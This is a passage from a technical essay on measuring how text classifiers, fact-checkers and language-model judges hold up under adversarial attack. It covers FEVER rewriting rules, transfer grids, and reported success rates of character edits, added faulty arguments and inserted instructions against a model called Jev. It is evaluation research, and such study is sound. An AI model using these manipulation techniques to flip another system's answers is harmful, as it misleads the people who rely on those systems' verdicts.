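| HexaF | 45.25 | 50.15 | 55.06 | 62.86 | 35.64 | 49.79 |
| Enhanced ESIM | 31.53 | 46.75 | 48.05 | 62.26 | 38.24 | 45.37 |
| TF-IDF + ESIM | 20.72 | 28.13 | 31.03 | 31.03 | 27.83 | 27.75 |
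| TF-IDF + DA | 18.32 | 21.82 | 26.43 | 26.43 | 20.72 | 22.74 |
| Average | 36.84 | 42.16 | 46.10 | 52.64 | 34.35 | 42.42 |

Each baseline has the same score on two different SEARs sets, 31.03 for one system and 26.43 for the other. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error in the published table seems more likely. Neither baseline reaches 33.33% anywhere, which is the score for answering "not enough info" to everything.

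### Why the most damaging attack came last

Paraphrasing lowered the scores most and still had the lowest potency, because only 34% of its claims were valid.

| Set of claims | Raw potency (%) | Correctness rate (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 63.16 | 89.5 | 56.53 |
| Unaltered claims | 44.79 | 97.0 | 43.46 |
| SEARs (9,999 claims) | 57.84 | 62.5 | 36.15 |
| SEARs (1,000 claims) | 53.90 | 55.0 | 29.65 |
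| SEARs (sentiment) | 47.36 | 50.0 | 23.68 |
| Paraphrase | 65.64 | 34.0 | 22.32 |

The paraphraser often chose a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, or put a pronoun where FEVER requires a name. SEARs tended to replace "a" with "the" or to delete words such as "only", which can change whether a claim is true. The hand-written rules failed less often, and mostly on sentences that matched a pattern by accident. For example, they changed "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" to "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer".

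Only the rules have a higher potency than the unaltered claims. The SEARs claims have a higher raw potency than the unaltered claims (57.84 against 44.79), so they weren't easier. Their potency ends up lower because the correctness rate reduces their score by more than a third and hardly reduces the score of the unaltered claims.

Multiplying by the correctness rate is also a rough correction. It gives the right number of errors on valid claims only if systems fail on valid and invalid claims equally often. Out of 1,000 paraphrased claims, about 660 were invalid and the average system got about 656 wrong, so all of its errors could have been on invalid claims. Out of 1,000 claims generated by the rules, only about 105 were invalid and the average system got about 632 wrong, so at least 527 errors were on valid claims. The high potency of the rules is therefore fairly secure, but the paraphrase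 results are little evidence of how well systems handle valid paraphrases.

The small samples add more doubt. With about 100 checked claims, a rate of 34% has a margin of error of roughly nine points. An error that size could reverse the order of paraphrasing and the sentiment version of SEARs, but the rules would still rank first.

### Recomputing the Transformer's resilience

The Transformer has the highest published resilience, 58.66%. It follows from the five scores in the system's row and the five correctness rates:

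(0.895 × 56.36 + 0.625 × 58.26 + 0.550 × 62.66 + 0.500 × 68.67 + 0.340 × 44.24) / (0.895 + 0.625 + 0.550 + 0.500 + 0.340) = 170.69 / 2.910 = 58.66

The unweighted average of the row is 58.04, so the weights matter little here. The choice of columns could matter more. The three SEARs columns are variants of one method and together carry 58% of the weight. Merging them into a single column lowers every system's resilience but does not change the order of the six systems.

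The Transformer scored only 57.04% on the official test, against 63.98% for NSMN, the winner of the competition. NSMN's resilience is 51.09%. Someone choosing between the two would pick NSMN by competition score but the Transformer by resilience.

### Splitting a score into four parts

A system's row average shows how it does overall, but not whether a particular attack suits it badly. To find that out, one can split each score into four parts:

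score = grand mean + attack effect + model effect + interaction

The grand mean is the average of all 30 scores. An attack's effect is its column average minus the grand mean, and a model's effect is its row average minus the grand mean. The *interaction* is what remains of each score after subtracting the grand mean and both effects.

Enhanced ESIM scored 31.53 on the rules. The grand mean is 42.42, the rules' effect is 36.84 − 42.42 = −5.58, and the system's effect is 45.37 − 42.42 = +2.95. Together they predict 39.79. The actual score is about 8.3 points lower, so Enhanced ESIM does worse on the rules than either its general level or their general difficulty can explain. These are the interactions for the whole table, in percentage points:

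| System | Rules | SEARs (9,999 claims) | SEARs (1,000 claims) | SEARs (sentiment) | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | +3.9 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 | −5.7 |
| NSMN | +3.6 | −2.7 | −1.1 | +3.5 | −3.3 |
| HexaF | +1.0 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +2.8 | −6.1 |
| Enhanced ESIM | −8.3 | +1.6 | −1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| TF-IDF + ESIM | −1.5 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −6.9 | +8.1 |
| TF-IDF + DA | +1.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 | −6.5 | +6.0 |

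A large interaction doesn't always mean that a model is especially strong or weak against an attack. The baselines have interactions of +8.1 and +6.0 on paraphrases, but they scored only 27.83 and 20.72 on them. Their scores are so low everywhere that a hard attack can't lower them by as many points as it lowers the other models' scores, which produces a positive interaction. Interactions also include sampling error. A score from 1,000 claims is uncertain by about three points either way, so NSMN's −2.7 on the SEARs set built from its own errors is only weak evidence that the targeting worked.

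The result for Enhanced ESIM holds despite both worries. Repeating the calculation without the two baselines, using only the four strong systems, gives a prediction of 39.86 and an interaction that is still −8.3. Thorne and colleagues also found a likely cause, which is that Enhanced ESIM labelled most of the rewritten claims "supported". It still retrieved complete evidence for 80.93% of the claims that needed it, compared with 86.04% before the rewriting, so the problem was mainly in how it judged the evidence.

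Dropping the two weak baselines also changes whether systems or attacks account for most of the variation in the scores (measured in squared deviations). Across all six systems, differences between systems account for 74% of the variation, differences between attacks for 19%, and interaction for 7%. Among the four strong systems, the shares are 20% for systems, 72% for attacks and 8% for interaction. The 74% mainly reflects the large gap between the strong systems and the baselines.

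A column can hide interactions of its own, because one "attack" may consist of several. Thorne and Vlachos broke down the effect of a slightly larger set of 65 rules on another 9,999 claims. These are the FEVER scores on the rewritten claims:

| System | Meaning kept (%) | Simple negation (%) | Complex negation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.21 | 40.37 | 28.81 |
| HexaF | 50.25 | 47.84 | 41.86 |
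| NSMN | 48.21 | 49.16 | 40.67 |
| Enhanced ESIM | 35.40 | 50.58 | 46.45 |

The Transformer ranks first of the four models when the meaning stays the same and last on both kinds of negation. The reverse is true of Enhanced ESIM. In a balanced sample that Thorne and Vlachos drew from such claims, about 60% came from rules that keep the meaning. A sample of negations only would have made the Transformer look like the weakest of the four and hidden Enhanced ESIM's particular weakness on claims that keep the meaning.

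### How far a score falls and where it ends

Another measure is how much of its original score a system loses under attack. The 2019 study gives both this loss and the score under attack for the rules, using the claims the rules applied to and the claims they produced.

| System | Before (%) | After (%) | Points lost | Share of score lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.87 | 56.36 | 17.51 | 24 |
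| NSMN | 68.77 | 48.85 | 19.92 | 29 |
| HexaF | 67.37 | 45.25 | 22.12 | 33 |
| Enhanced ESIM | 62.76 | 31.53 | 31.23 | 50 |
| TF-IDF + ESIM | 32.83 | 20.72 | 12.11 | 37 |
| TF-IDF + DA | 27.73 | 18.32 | 9.41 | 34 |

The worst system, TF-IDF + DA, looks the most robust when measured by points lost. It lost only 9.41 points, but it started with 27.73 and so had few to lose.

Dividing the loss by the starting score makes the comparison fairer. The Transformer then comes first, and the two baselines fall between HexaF and Enhanced ESIM. This ratio resembles an attack success rate but isn't quite one, because a system may get some claims right after rewriting that it got wrong before, and one original claim can have several rewritten versions.

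The score after an attack, like accuracy under attack, matters more to someone deploying a system, but the share of the score lost, like attack success rate, is a better measure of resistance. Resilience is an average of scores after attacks, so it depends on a model's ordinary accuracy as well as its resistance.

### Does resilience show that the systems generalise?

Thorne and colleagues observed that, apart from the Transformer, systems that scored higher in the original competition were more resilient. They concluded that the top systems had captured the meaning of the claims better, and that the competition was "adequate in assessing their generalization abilities".

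The correlation between competition score and resilience comes mostly from the gap between the strong systems and the baselines. Across all six systems it is 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, but among the four strong systems alone it is −0.63. Four systems are too few for a firm conclusion either way, but they don't support the idea that a better competition score goes with more resilience.

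Whether the Transformer is an exception also depends on which original scores one uses. The competition scores come from a separate blind test set, whereas the attacks rewrote claims from FEVER's development data. On the development claims that the rules applied to, the Transformer scored highest of the six, at 73.87. These scores rank the systems in the same order as resilience does, and among the top four their correlation with resilience is almost 1, compared with −0.63 for the competition scores. On this comparison the Transformer is not an exception, because it was the most accurate system both before and after the attacks.

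It is unclear why the Transformer does so much better on these claims than on the blind test. The rules didn't select easier claims, since Thorne and Vlachos measured 72.70% on the matching claims in their half of the development data and 72.99% on the whole half. Malon (2019), who built the system, reports a much lower 58.44% on the full development set in *Team Papelo*, close to the blind-test result, and neither paper explains the difference. Training on the development claims would explain it, but Thorne and Vlachos write that only HexaF's released version had used them for training. If the higher figure is inflated, the Transformer's resilience may be too, because the attacks used rewritten claims from the same data.

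Even a perfect correlation between the original score and resilience would not show that systems generalise to unseen distributions. The competition's claims came from the same collection as the training claims, so the original score is a kind of clean accuracy. Resilience is accuracy on altered versions of similar claims. If every attack removed a third of every system's score, the two measures would correlate perfectly, but systems would differ in resilience only because they differed in clean accuracy.

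The authors' reading has some merit, though, because they wrote the rules from patterns in the training data, not from any system's mistakes, and gave every system the same claims. By the definitions used here, that column is closer to a test of generalisation than to a direct attack. It shows which systems cope with unfamiliar wording, but not how they would do on claims from politicians or newspapers, because the topics, the Wikipedia articles and the facts behind the claims all stayed the same.

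The Transformer's behaviour is another reason for caution. Malon's system compares a claim with each candidate sentence separately, and answers "not enough info" if no sentence supports or refutes the claim. After the rewriting, it recognised fewer sentences as relevant. The share of claims for which it returned complete evidence fell from 71.47% to 50.00%, although 97.93% of the sentences it returned were right. It then mostly answered "not enough info", which needs no evidence and is right for a third of the claims in a balanced set.

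Claims labelled "not enough info" can contribute at most 33.33 of the Transformer's 56.36 points on the rules. At least 23 points must therefore come from supported or refuted claims with correct evidence, so the system wasn't just giving the default answer. But it probably owes much of its lead on the mixed set to that default, because it was the worst of the four strong systems on negated claims, which are never labelled "not enough info".

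A cautious default may be desirable in a fact-checker, since withholding a verdict does less harm than declaring a false claim supported. But a system can default to caution without understanding the reworded claim. To distinguish the two, one would have to score each label separately or test the systems only on supported and refuted claims.

### FEVER 2.0 as a second test

In the FEVER 2.0 competition, some teams built systems, others wrote claims to defeat them, and the builders could then submit repairs. The attackers could try small batches of claims on eight systems before the final test. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, report the results:

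| System | Score on the original FEVER test (%) | Resilience (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Papelo (the Transformer) | 57.36 | 37.31 |
| UCLMR (HexaF) | 62.52 | 35.83 |
| DOMLIN | 68.46 | 35.82 |
| CUNLP | 67.08 | 32.92 |
| UNC (NSMN) | 64.21 | 30.47 |
| Athene (Enhanced ESIM) | 61.58 | 25.35 |
| GPLSI | 58.07 | 19.63 |
| Baseline | 27.45 | 11.06 |

The Transformer again has the highest resilience, although it ranks seventh of eight on the original test. Its lead over HexaF has shrunk from 8.6 points to 1.5. The correlation between the two columns is 0.80 with the baseline and 0.37 without it, so, as in the 2019 study, a single weak system produces most of the apparent link. Always answering "not enough info" would score 33.33% on a set with equal numbers of each label, and five of these eight systems scored lower than that.

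Some attacks were too hard to show which systems resisted them better. One team wrote claims that require combining facts about the area or size of regions, and every system had a FEVER score of zero on them. The scores were also zero on another team's paraphrases because no system found the right evidence, even though the systems labelled 43% of them correctly on average.

In the repair phase, the CUNLP team raised its system's resilience from 32.92% to 36.61%, but this row average hides uneven changes across types of attack. *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) compares the old and new versions on each type of attack that the team itself had written. The score rose from 27.46% to 42.25% on altered dates, for which the team had added a set of arithmetic rules, and from 16.95% to 40.68% on claims that join two statements. But it fell from 19.77% to 17.44% on claims that need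 evidence from several articles, and stayed at zero on those that also require comparing dates. The higher average came from repairs to particular weaknesses, so it may not carry over to kinds of attack the team hadn't thought of.

These systems all date from 2018 to 2020, and fact-checkers built on large language models have appeared since. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) count 38 attacks that work by changing or inventing claims in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*. Most studies use FEVER data, but their results are still hard to compare because the field has no common set of models, measures and limits on what an attacker may change. One benchmark that the survey covers, FactEval, applies 17 kinds of alteration to several language models. Gemma 7B Instruct performed best when the prompt contained few or no examples, while Mistral did better when the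 prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. For such models, each row of the table therefore has to specify the prompt as well as the model.

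## Running an attack made for one model on another

Adversarial examples made against one text classifier often fool others, though usually less often. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that text attacks lost much of their strength on a model with a different architecture or different training data. This loss helps distinguish robustness to attack from generalisation. A model given examples made for another classifier has to handle odd text, but the attack did not search for that model's own errors.

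### The source-by-target grid

A *source-by-target grid* has a row for each source model, which the attack searches for errors, and a column for each target model, which labels the texts the attack produces. To fill in the grid, a tester runs the same attack against every model, saves the final text for each test item, and gives all the saved texts to every model. Scores on the diagonal come from direct attacks, because the source and target are the same model. All other scores come from transferred attacks.

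The saved files have to include the attempts that failed, since every model scores 0% on a file of its own errors alone.

Let C be a model's clean accuracy, T its average accuracy on the files made for other models, and D its accuracy under direct attack. The total loss splits in two:

C − D = (C − T) + (T − D)

Suppose a classifier scores 92% on unaltered reviews, 80% on examples made for other models and 35% under direct attack. Of the 57 points it loses under direct attack, 12 are also lost on examples made for other models, and the other 45 are lost only when the search targets this classifier.

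The argument for reading T − D as the effect of the search has three premises:

- Examples made for other models act as a shifted test set. They are unusual texts, but nobody picked them by looking at this model's answers.
- The direct attack starts from the same texts and may make the same changes. It differs only in using this model's answers to choose among them.
- The two sets of examples are otherwise alike, for instance in how many are valid.

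If all three hold, the choosing explains the difference between the scores. Even then, T − D is a low estimate, because a real attack misses some errors that a perfect search would find.

A model can score high or low on each measure, which gives four patterns:

| Accuracy under direct attack | Accuracy under transferred attack | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model resists this search and copes with the altered text, or the attack is weak against everything |
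| Low | High | The model copes with altered text, but has errors of its own that a search can find |
| Low | Low | The model fails even on examples made for others, through shared errors, general weakness or invalid examples |
| High | Low | The search is failing, since examples that fool the model exist and the attack hasn't found them |

A model with a low direct score and a high transferred score gives the clearest evidence that robustness to attack and generalisation differ. When both scores are low, the gap between them can't be large. For example, a model with a transferred score of 10% can score at most 10 points lower under direct attack, however good the attack's search is.

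A model can have a high direct score and a low transferred score when the query limit is small or a defence makes the confidence scores useless for guiding the attack. The direct attack then misses examples that would fool the model, even though an attacker could always submit the transferred ones.

### NSMN and the rules derived from its own answers

Two columns of the FEVER fact-checking table allow a rough version of this calculation. Thorne and colleagues derived one set of rewriting rules from the answers of the system NSMN to 9,999 claims, and took another from an attack on a sentiment classifier. Only the first set was therefore built from NSMN's own errors. Neither set was built for the other three strong systems, so their results in the two columns show how much harder the first set is in general.

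| System | Sentiment rules: FEVER score (%) | NSMN rules: FEVER score (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 64.56 | 47.85 | −16.7 |
| Transformer | 68.67 | 58.26 | −10.4 |
| HexaF | 62.86 | 50.15 | −12.7 |
| Enhanced ESIM | 62.26 | 46.75 | −15.5 |

NSMN loses 16.7 points and the other three lose 12.9 on average, so NSMN loses an extra 3.8. (The two baselines score too low on both sets to be useful here.)

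Each score comes from 1,000 claims. If all the samples are treated as independent, the 3.8-point difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which puts it roughly 1.5 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. The true standard error is probably smaller, because the systems answered the same claims and tend to get the same ones wrong, but the published averages don't allow a better estimate.

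The sets of claims also differ in quality. About 62.5% of the claims from the NSMN rules were valid, compared with 50% of those from the sentiment rules, and invalid claims may affect some systems more than others. Enhanced ESIM lost almost as much as NSMN even though nobody had targeted it. The result is therefore only suggestive, though it points in the expected direction.

A third set of rules came from a smaller search, which used NSMN's answers to only 1,000 claims. With those rules, NSMN loses 11.2 points relative to the sentiment rules, only 1.9 more than the 9.3 the other three lose. A smaller search should have a smaller effect, but a difference this small could easily be noise.

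The other systems therefore share most of NSMN's loss. The NSMN rules may suit the wording of FEVER claims better than rules from film reviews do. Or the systems may make similar mistakes, in which case examples made for one are not a neutral test of the others.

### Errors that models share

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) ran the largest study of this question for text classifiers, *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. They trained 63 models on each of two tasks, sorting news stories by topic and film reviews by sentiment. Some were convolutional networks (CNNs), LSTMs and two-way LSTMs (BiLSTMs) of various depths, which read words, characters or both. The rest were from the BERT family (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT).

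The team attacked every model on 1,000 test texts with two attacks that swap words for dictionary synonyms. PWWS changes one word after another and keeps the best swap each time, while GA, a genetic algorithm, breeds a population of altered texts. From each model's successful examples, the team drew 500 at random and gave them to the other models. The *transfer rate* is the share of these that the target misclassifies. For PWWS on news stories, the average rates in per cent were:

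| Source | Target: LSTM | Target: BiLSTM | Target: CNN | Target: BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| BiLSTM | 38.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| CNN | 34.3 | 33.4 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT family | 35.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

The diagonal entries here compare different models from the same family rather than showing direct attacks, because a model would misclassify all 500 of its own successful examples. Each target does worst on examples from its own family. A BERT-type model gets about 81% of the LSTM examples right but only 60% of those made for other BERT-type models, so the choice of source alone can change T by about 20 points.

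Transfer also depends on direction. Examples made for BERT-type models fool LSTMs fairly often, but the reverse is rare. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT-type models spread their attention over more words, so a few substitutions are less likely to change the label.

The selection of examples may explain part of the asymmetry. In a separate experiment, PWWS succeeded on 64.1% of news texts against a representative LSTM and on 33.2% against BERT. Multiplying each success rate by the matching transfer rate gives about 12% of all attacked texts in each direction. The figure is rough because it combines two experiments and ignores failed attempts, some of which might fool the other model. But it shows that testing only successful attacks can make transfer look more one-sided than it is.

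To find out which differences between models matter most, the researchers varied one feature at a time. They measured a base rate for each target by training the same design twice from different random starting values, then attacking one copy and testing the other. They compared every other transfer rate with that base rate, because a fragile target misclassifies many examples whatever their source. For example, a transfer rate of 70% for a model with a base rate of 90% is a larger drop than a transfer rate of 50% for a model with a base rate of 60%.

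| Feature that differs between source and target | PWWS, news (points from base) | PWWS, reviews | GA, news | GA, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of input (words, word pieces or characters) | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors the model starts from | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Capacity (number of layers) | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in all four columns, but the differences under GA are small, so how neutral a source is depends on the attack as well as on the two models. For attacks like PWWS, a tester is more likely to get a reasonably neutral T from sources that read text in a different form. Adding layers or changing the word vectors is unlikely to help much. Models with randomly initialised word vectors even misclassified slightly more of the examples made for models with pretrained GloVe vectors (48.1%) than of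 those made for models of the same type (45.7%).

The shared errors seem to come largely from shared training data. Yuan and colleagues used another genetic algorithm to find a small group of models whose combined errors would represent those of the whole pool. They scored each candidate group by how well its best member's examples transferred to each model in the pool, using the result from the less successful of the two attacks. Examples made by attacking the group's averaged output transferred better than those made on single models, but adding models beyond six helped little. *SEP-Attack* (2026) builds on this idea by generating examples on a group of stand-in models and then selecting those most likely to transfer.

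The researchers extracted general replacement rules from a group of six models, such as changing "excellent" to "splendid" in a negative review. In the training reviews, "splendid" showed no association with the negative label, so a model trained on them would tend to treat it as a sign of a positive review. The researchers also wrote rules without any model, using only how often each word occurred with each label in the training texts. These rules flipped 39.6% of correct answers on news and 79.0% on reviews, averaged over all 63 models.

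The count-based rules don't use any model's errors, so the altered reviews are a shifted test set by the definitions used here. But the shift targets weak points in the training data, so any model trained on that data is likely to perform worse on the altered reviews.

Models can also share errors without sharing training data. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes word sequences made to mislead an LSTM trained on the short film reviews in SST. These sequences cut the accuracy of a second LSTM, trained on IMDb, by 18% to 34%, and the accuracy of a BERT model trained on SST by 14% to 51%.

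Shared errors lower T but don't change D, so they shrink the gap. A small gap may therefore mean either that the search adds little or that the source model was too similar to the target.

### How a weak search hides the difference

A feeble direct attack also shrinks the gap, by leaving D too high. Yuan and colleagues' replacement rules show how much this can matter. The rules need no queries to the target, so one can compare them with attacks that do search it. All three could change at most 30% of the words. These are the success rates on news stories:

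| Target | Ready-made rules (%) | PWWS (%) | GA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 75.9 | 64.1 | 80.7 |
| CNN | 75.1 | 76.1 | 88.7 |
| BERT | 33.0 | 33.2 | 65.5 |

Searching BERT directly with PWWS adds only 0.2 points to the effect of the ready-made rules, while searching it with GA adds 32.5. The LSTM does worse against the rules than against PWWS, an odd pattern in which the direct score is high and the transferred score is low. PWWS, with about 176 queries per text, missed errors that the rules exposed. GA used about 368 queries per text and found more.

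The rules had an advantage on these targets because they came from models in the same pool. But when the team repeated the process for natural language inference, the new rules also worked on three models outside the pool. They flipped 68.4% to 73.8% of SNLI answers, while TextFooler, which searched each model with about 24 queries per pair, flipped 67.7% to 75.8%.

Recent work on *decision models* covers a wider range of searches. A decision model takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text, so one model can serve as a classifier for many tasks. The best known is Jev, which TypeSafe released in 2026. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran eight text-editing attacks against Jev, then tested the same altered texts on five other decision models. The table covers only altered texts from which two separate language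 models could still recover the right answer. The averages and gaps are calculated from the published rates.

| Attack | What it changes | Average queries per text | Success on Jev, direct (%) | Average success on five others, transferred (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | Characters | 5,756 | 93.1 | 20.3 | 72.8 |
| SememePSO | Words | 2,027 | 37.4 | 12.2 | 25.2 |
| TextFooler | Words | 329 | 17.0 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
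| DeepWordBug | Characters | 115 | 20.3 | 8.5 | 11.8 |
| PromptAttack-S2 | Sentences | 16 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| PromptAttack-S3 | Sentences | 14 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| StressTest | Sentences | 13 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| SCPN | Sentences | 11 | 5.4 | 8.5 | −3.1 |

There is hardly any gap with under 20 queries and a very large one with thousands. Someone who used only the four sentence attacks would conclude that Jev has no special weakness to attacks made for it. The comparison isn't controlled, because the attacks differ in more than their number of queries, and the query counts come from only some of the tasks.

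This is only one row of a grid, since Lan and colleagues didn't run the attacks against the other five models, so the gap compares Jev with other models rather than one model's direct score with its transferred score. General weakness in Jev can't explain the 72.8 points, because if Jev were simply the weakest of the six, it should also have done clearly worse on the sentence attacks, and it didn't.

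Varying the search on a single model avoids the need to compare models. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the first proposed change with the result of a full search on Jev, across 465 pairings of a question with an attack method. The first proposal flipped 13.1% of correct answers and the full search flipped 43.2%. Attacks that ended within 24 queries, about one round of searching, had already flipped 29.0%. The full search's extra 30.1 points combine the effects of more attempts, the choice among them and the feedback from Jev's answers, so they don't isolate the effect of feedback.

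*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) reports a more extreme contrast. In 10,240 paired tests, fixed texts of a kind known to mislead language models changed none of Jev's correct answers, but a search guided by Jev's answers succeeded on 58 of 180 targets. On a different collection, however, Lan and colleagues inserted fixed instructions into the material to be judged and changed 46.3% of Jev's correct answers, counting an answer as changed if any of four versions changed it. A fixed set can thus look harmless or damaging depending on what is in it, and neither fixed-text result shows how the model would fare against a search.

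Shared errors and weak searches both make the gap too small, so a large gap is better evidence than a small one. The main risk with a large gap is that a long search may have produced more invalid examples. In Lan and colleagues' full set of perturbations, Jev's direct rate falls from 69.7% to 36.6% once the altered texts have to pass the answer check, and the average for the other five models falls from 46.8% to 17.5%. The gap shrinks only from 22.9 to 19.1 points, so invalid examples inflate both rates but don't explain most of the gap.

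### Attacks that transfer without losing strength

The older finding that transferred attacks are weaker than direct ones still holds for some kinds of change but not for others. Hu and colleagues also sent the texts they had made against Jev to eight openly available decision models, without any further search. Over all methods, the attacks flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct answers and between 34.0% and 51.7% of the other models'. The averages hide a clear division:

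| Change to the input | Jev, direct (%) | Eight other models, transferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 24.1 | 6.7–12.7 |
| Synonyms | 9.1 | 3.2–10.4 |
| Paraphrased sentence | 8.0 | 5.3–13.6 |
| Evidence in a different order | 72.0 | 5.9–50.0 |
| Added background, opinions or faulty arguments | 67.5 | 54.4–90.9 |
| Added instructions | 76.6 | 44.0–84.2 |

Character edits lose about half their strength or more on every model. Reordering the evidence loses more than half its strength on all but one model, although only 25 questions were available to test reordering on Jev. Added background, opinions and arguments work better on five of the eight models than on Jev.

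Whether an attack transfers again seems to depend on how much searching it took. Successful character edits took a median of 578 queries to find, whereas successful additions of background, arguments or instructions took 24. An error that takes hundreds of queries to find is likely to be peculiar to one model. A faulty argument that causes an error in Jev after only a few queries probably exploits a weakness common to such models, in which case the transferred score is low even though nobody searched for errors on the target model.

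Hu and colleagues call the transferred rates lower bounds, because a search against each of the eight models might find more errors. Like Lan and colleagues, they ran their search only against Jev, so neither study gives the direct scores needed to compute T − D for the other models.

### Why the grid says little about new domains

Like the FEVER attacks, the attacks in a source-by-target grid change the wording of the test texts but not where the texts come from. A high T on a grid built from IMDb reviews therefore does not show how well a model would do on critics' sentences or tweets.

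A model can cope well with one kind of altered text and badly with another. Hu and colleagues report that Open-Jev-9B, one of their eight open models, is the most consistent of the models tested on JevBench, which rewords questions harmlessly and checks whether the answers still agree. Yet it lost 45.5% of its correct answers on the examples made for Jev, even though both tests use fixed texts that were not chosen based on its errors.

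A tester can fill this gap by adding a row of unaltered texts from a new source, labelled by the same standard. Each model's column then has a clean score, an out-of-distribution score, several transferred scores and a direct score. If a model does well on the new source and on examples made for other models but badly under direct attack, it is vulnerable to the attack's search. If it does badly on the new source, it generalises poorly, whatever its attack scores.

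## Checking that attack scores are valid

An attack counts as successful when the model's answer no longer matches the original label. This mismatch is a fault in the model only if the original label still fits the altered text, and often it doesn't.

### Altered texts that no longer deserve their label

*From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that was scored as a success although the classifier was right. BERT-Attack changed "love" to "hate" in a positive film review that begins "I love the way that it took chances", and the classifier switched to "negative". The researchers also hired people to judge the output of three attacks. A text counted as valid if it kept both its label and the meaning of the words that decide the label. On average, only 20.0% of texts from a synonym attack were valid, 25.5% from an attack that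 uses a language model to propose words that fit the context, and 31.5% from a typing-error attack.

An attack keeps any change that flips the prediction, and against an accurate classifier the easiest such change may be one that alters the text's meaning. Stricter rules about which changes are allowed prevent this. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) sorts the possible rules into four groups: keeping the meaning, keeping the grammar, staying close to the original wording, and not arousing a reader's suspicion. In the paper's tests, stricter rules also cut TextFooler's success rate from over 80% to under 20%. Two attacks with different rules therefore can't be compared by success rate, since the higher rate may come from looser rules instead of a better search.

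People also find it hard to write valid word-level attacks. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers replaced words by hand to fool a classifier, and their success rate fell to 49% once the altered text had to keep its original sentiment and sound natural.

But some attacks do keep the label. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people labelled 100 attacked IMDb reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. Reviewers usually repeat their verdict in a long review, so changing a few words seldom reverses it. Researchers therefore have to check validity for each attack on each dataset.

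Researchers increasingly use a language model for this check, so the model's judgments need checking too. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people re-judged 150 examples. Their agreement with the automated judge on whether the meaning had survived was 0.68 and 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models that write free text, whether an attack succeeded is also a matter of judgment. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), eight evaluators of the same responses gave success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%.

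Throwing out invalid examples after the attack has finished can also make a model look more robust than it is. Most attacks stop at the first change that flips the model's prediction. If that change is invalid, the attack might have found a valid one a few queries later, so checking validity during the search is better.

### A stricter count of successes

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, argue that published success rates are exaggerated for two reasons. The usual formula ignores changes to the true label, and it assumes that the attacked system has no defence. Their replacement counts an attack on text x as a success only if it passes three tests:

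AS(x) = 1 if f(x′) ≠ y, detect(x′) = "real" and the true label of x′ is still y; otherwise 0

success rate = average of AS(x) over the texts that f labelled correctly before the attack

Here x′ is the altered text, f is the classifier and y is the original label. "Detect" is a second classifier meant to recognise altered texts. A detector that flagged every text would reduce the success rate to zero, so they also report how often their detector flags unaltered texts.

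The team fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on MultiNLI (inference) and AG News (sorting news stories by topic). They ran five attacks on 100 examples from each dataset. The detector, a BERT model trained on genuine texts and TextFooler's altered versions, wrongly flagged 6.6% of genuine texts on MultiNLI and 0.8% on AG News. They used GPT-4 to check whether an attack had changed an example's true label.

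TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL on MultiNLI fell from 94.9% under the old formula to 6% under the new one. DeepWordBug, which changes characters, had the smallest drop on MultiNLI, at 51.5 points. Its rate fell by 20.3 points on AG News.

The new figure combines two different corrections. On MultiNLI, attacks like TextFooler changed the true label of about 40% of the texts. Subtracting 40 points from the 94.9% success rate would leave about 55%, so the detector must account for most of the remaining fall to 6%. This calculation is rough because the 40% is an average over all 19 models.

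The attacks also looked for errors using only the classifier, without feedback from the detector, so they were in effect transferred attacks on the combined system. An attacker who could query the whole system might find texts that get past both parts, so 6% is probably too low an estimate for a direct attack. The 55% is the better estimate of GPT2-XL's own weakness.

Gupta and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 mislabels 10–20% of the altered texts, so its mistakes could account for up to half of a 40% rate. On the other hand, one of the researchers read a sample of TextFooler's MultiNLI texts and found 35% of them incomprehensible or impossible to label. The new formula doesn't check whether a text makes sense, so it could still count some of these as successes. The old formula clearly overstates success, but it is less certain by how much.

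### Two models that change places

Attack success rate and accuracy under attack can rank two models differently when their clean accuracy differs, and checking validity can change the ranking again. Suppose a tester runs the same attack on two models, using the same 100 reviews:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
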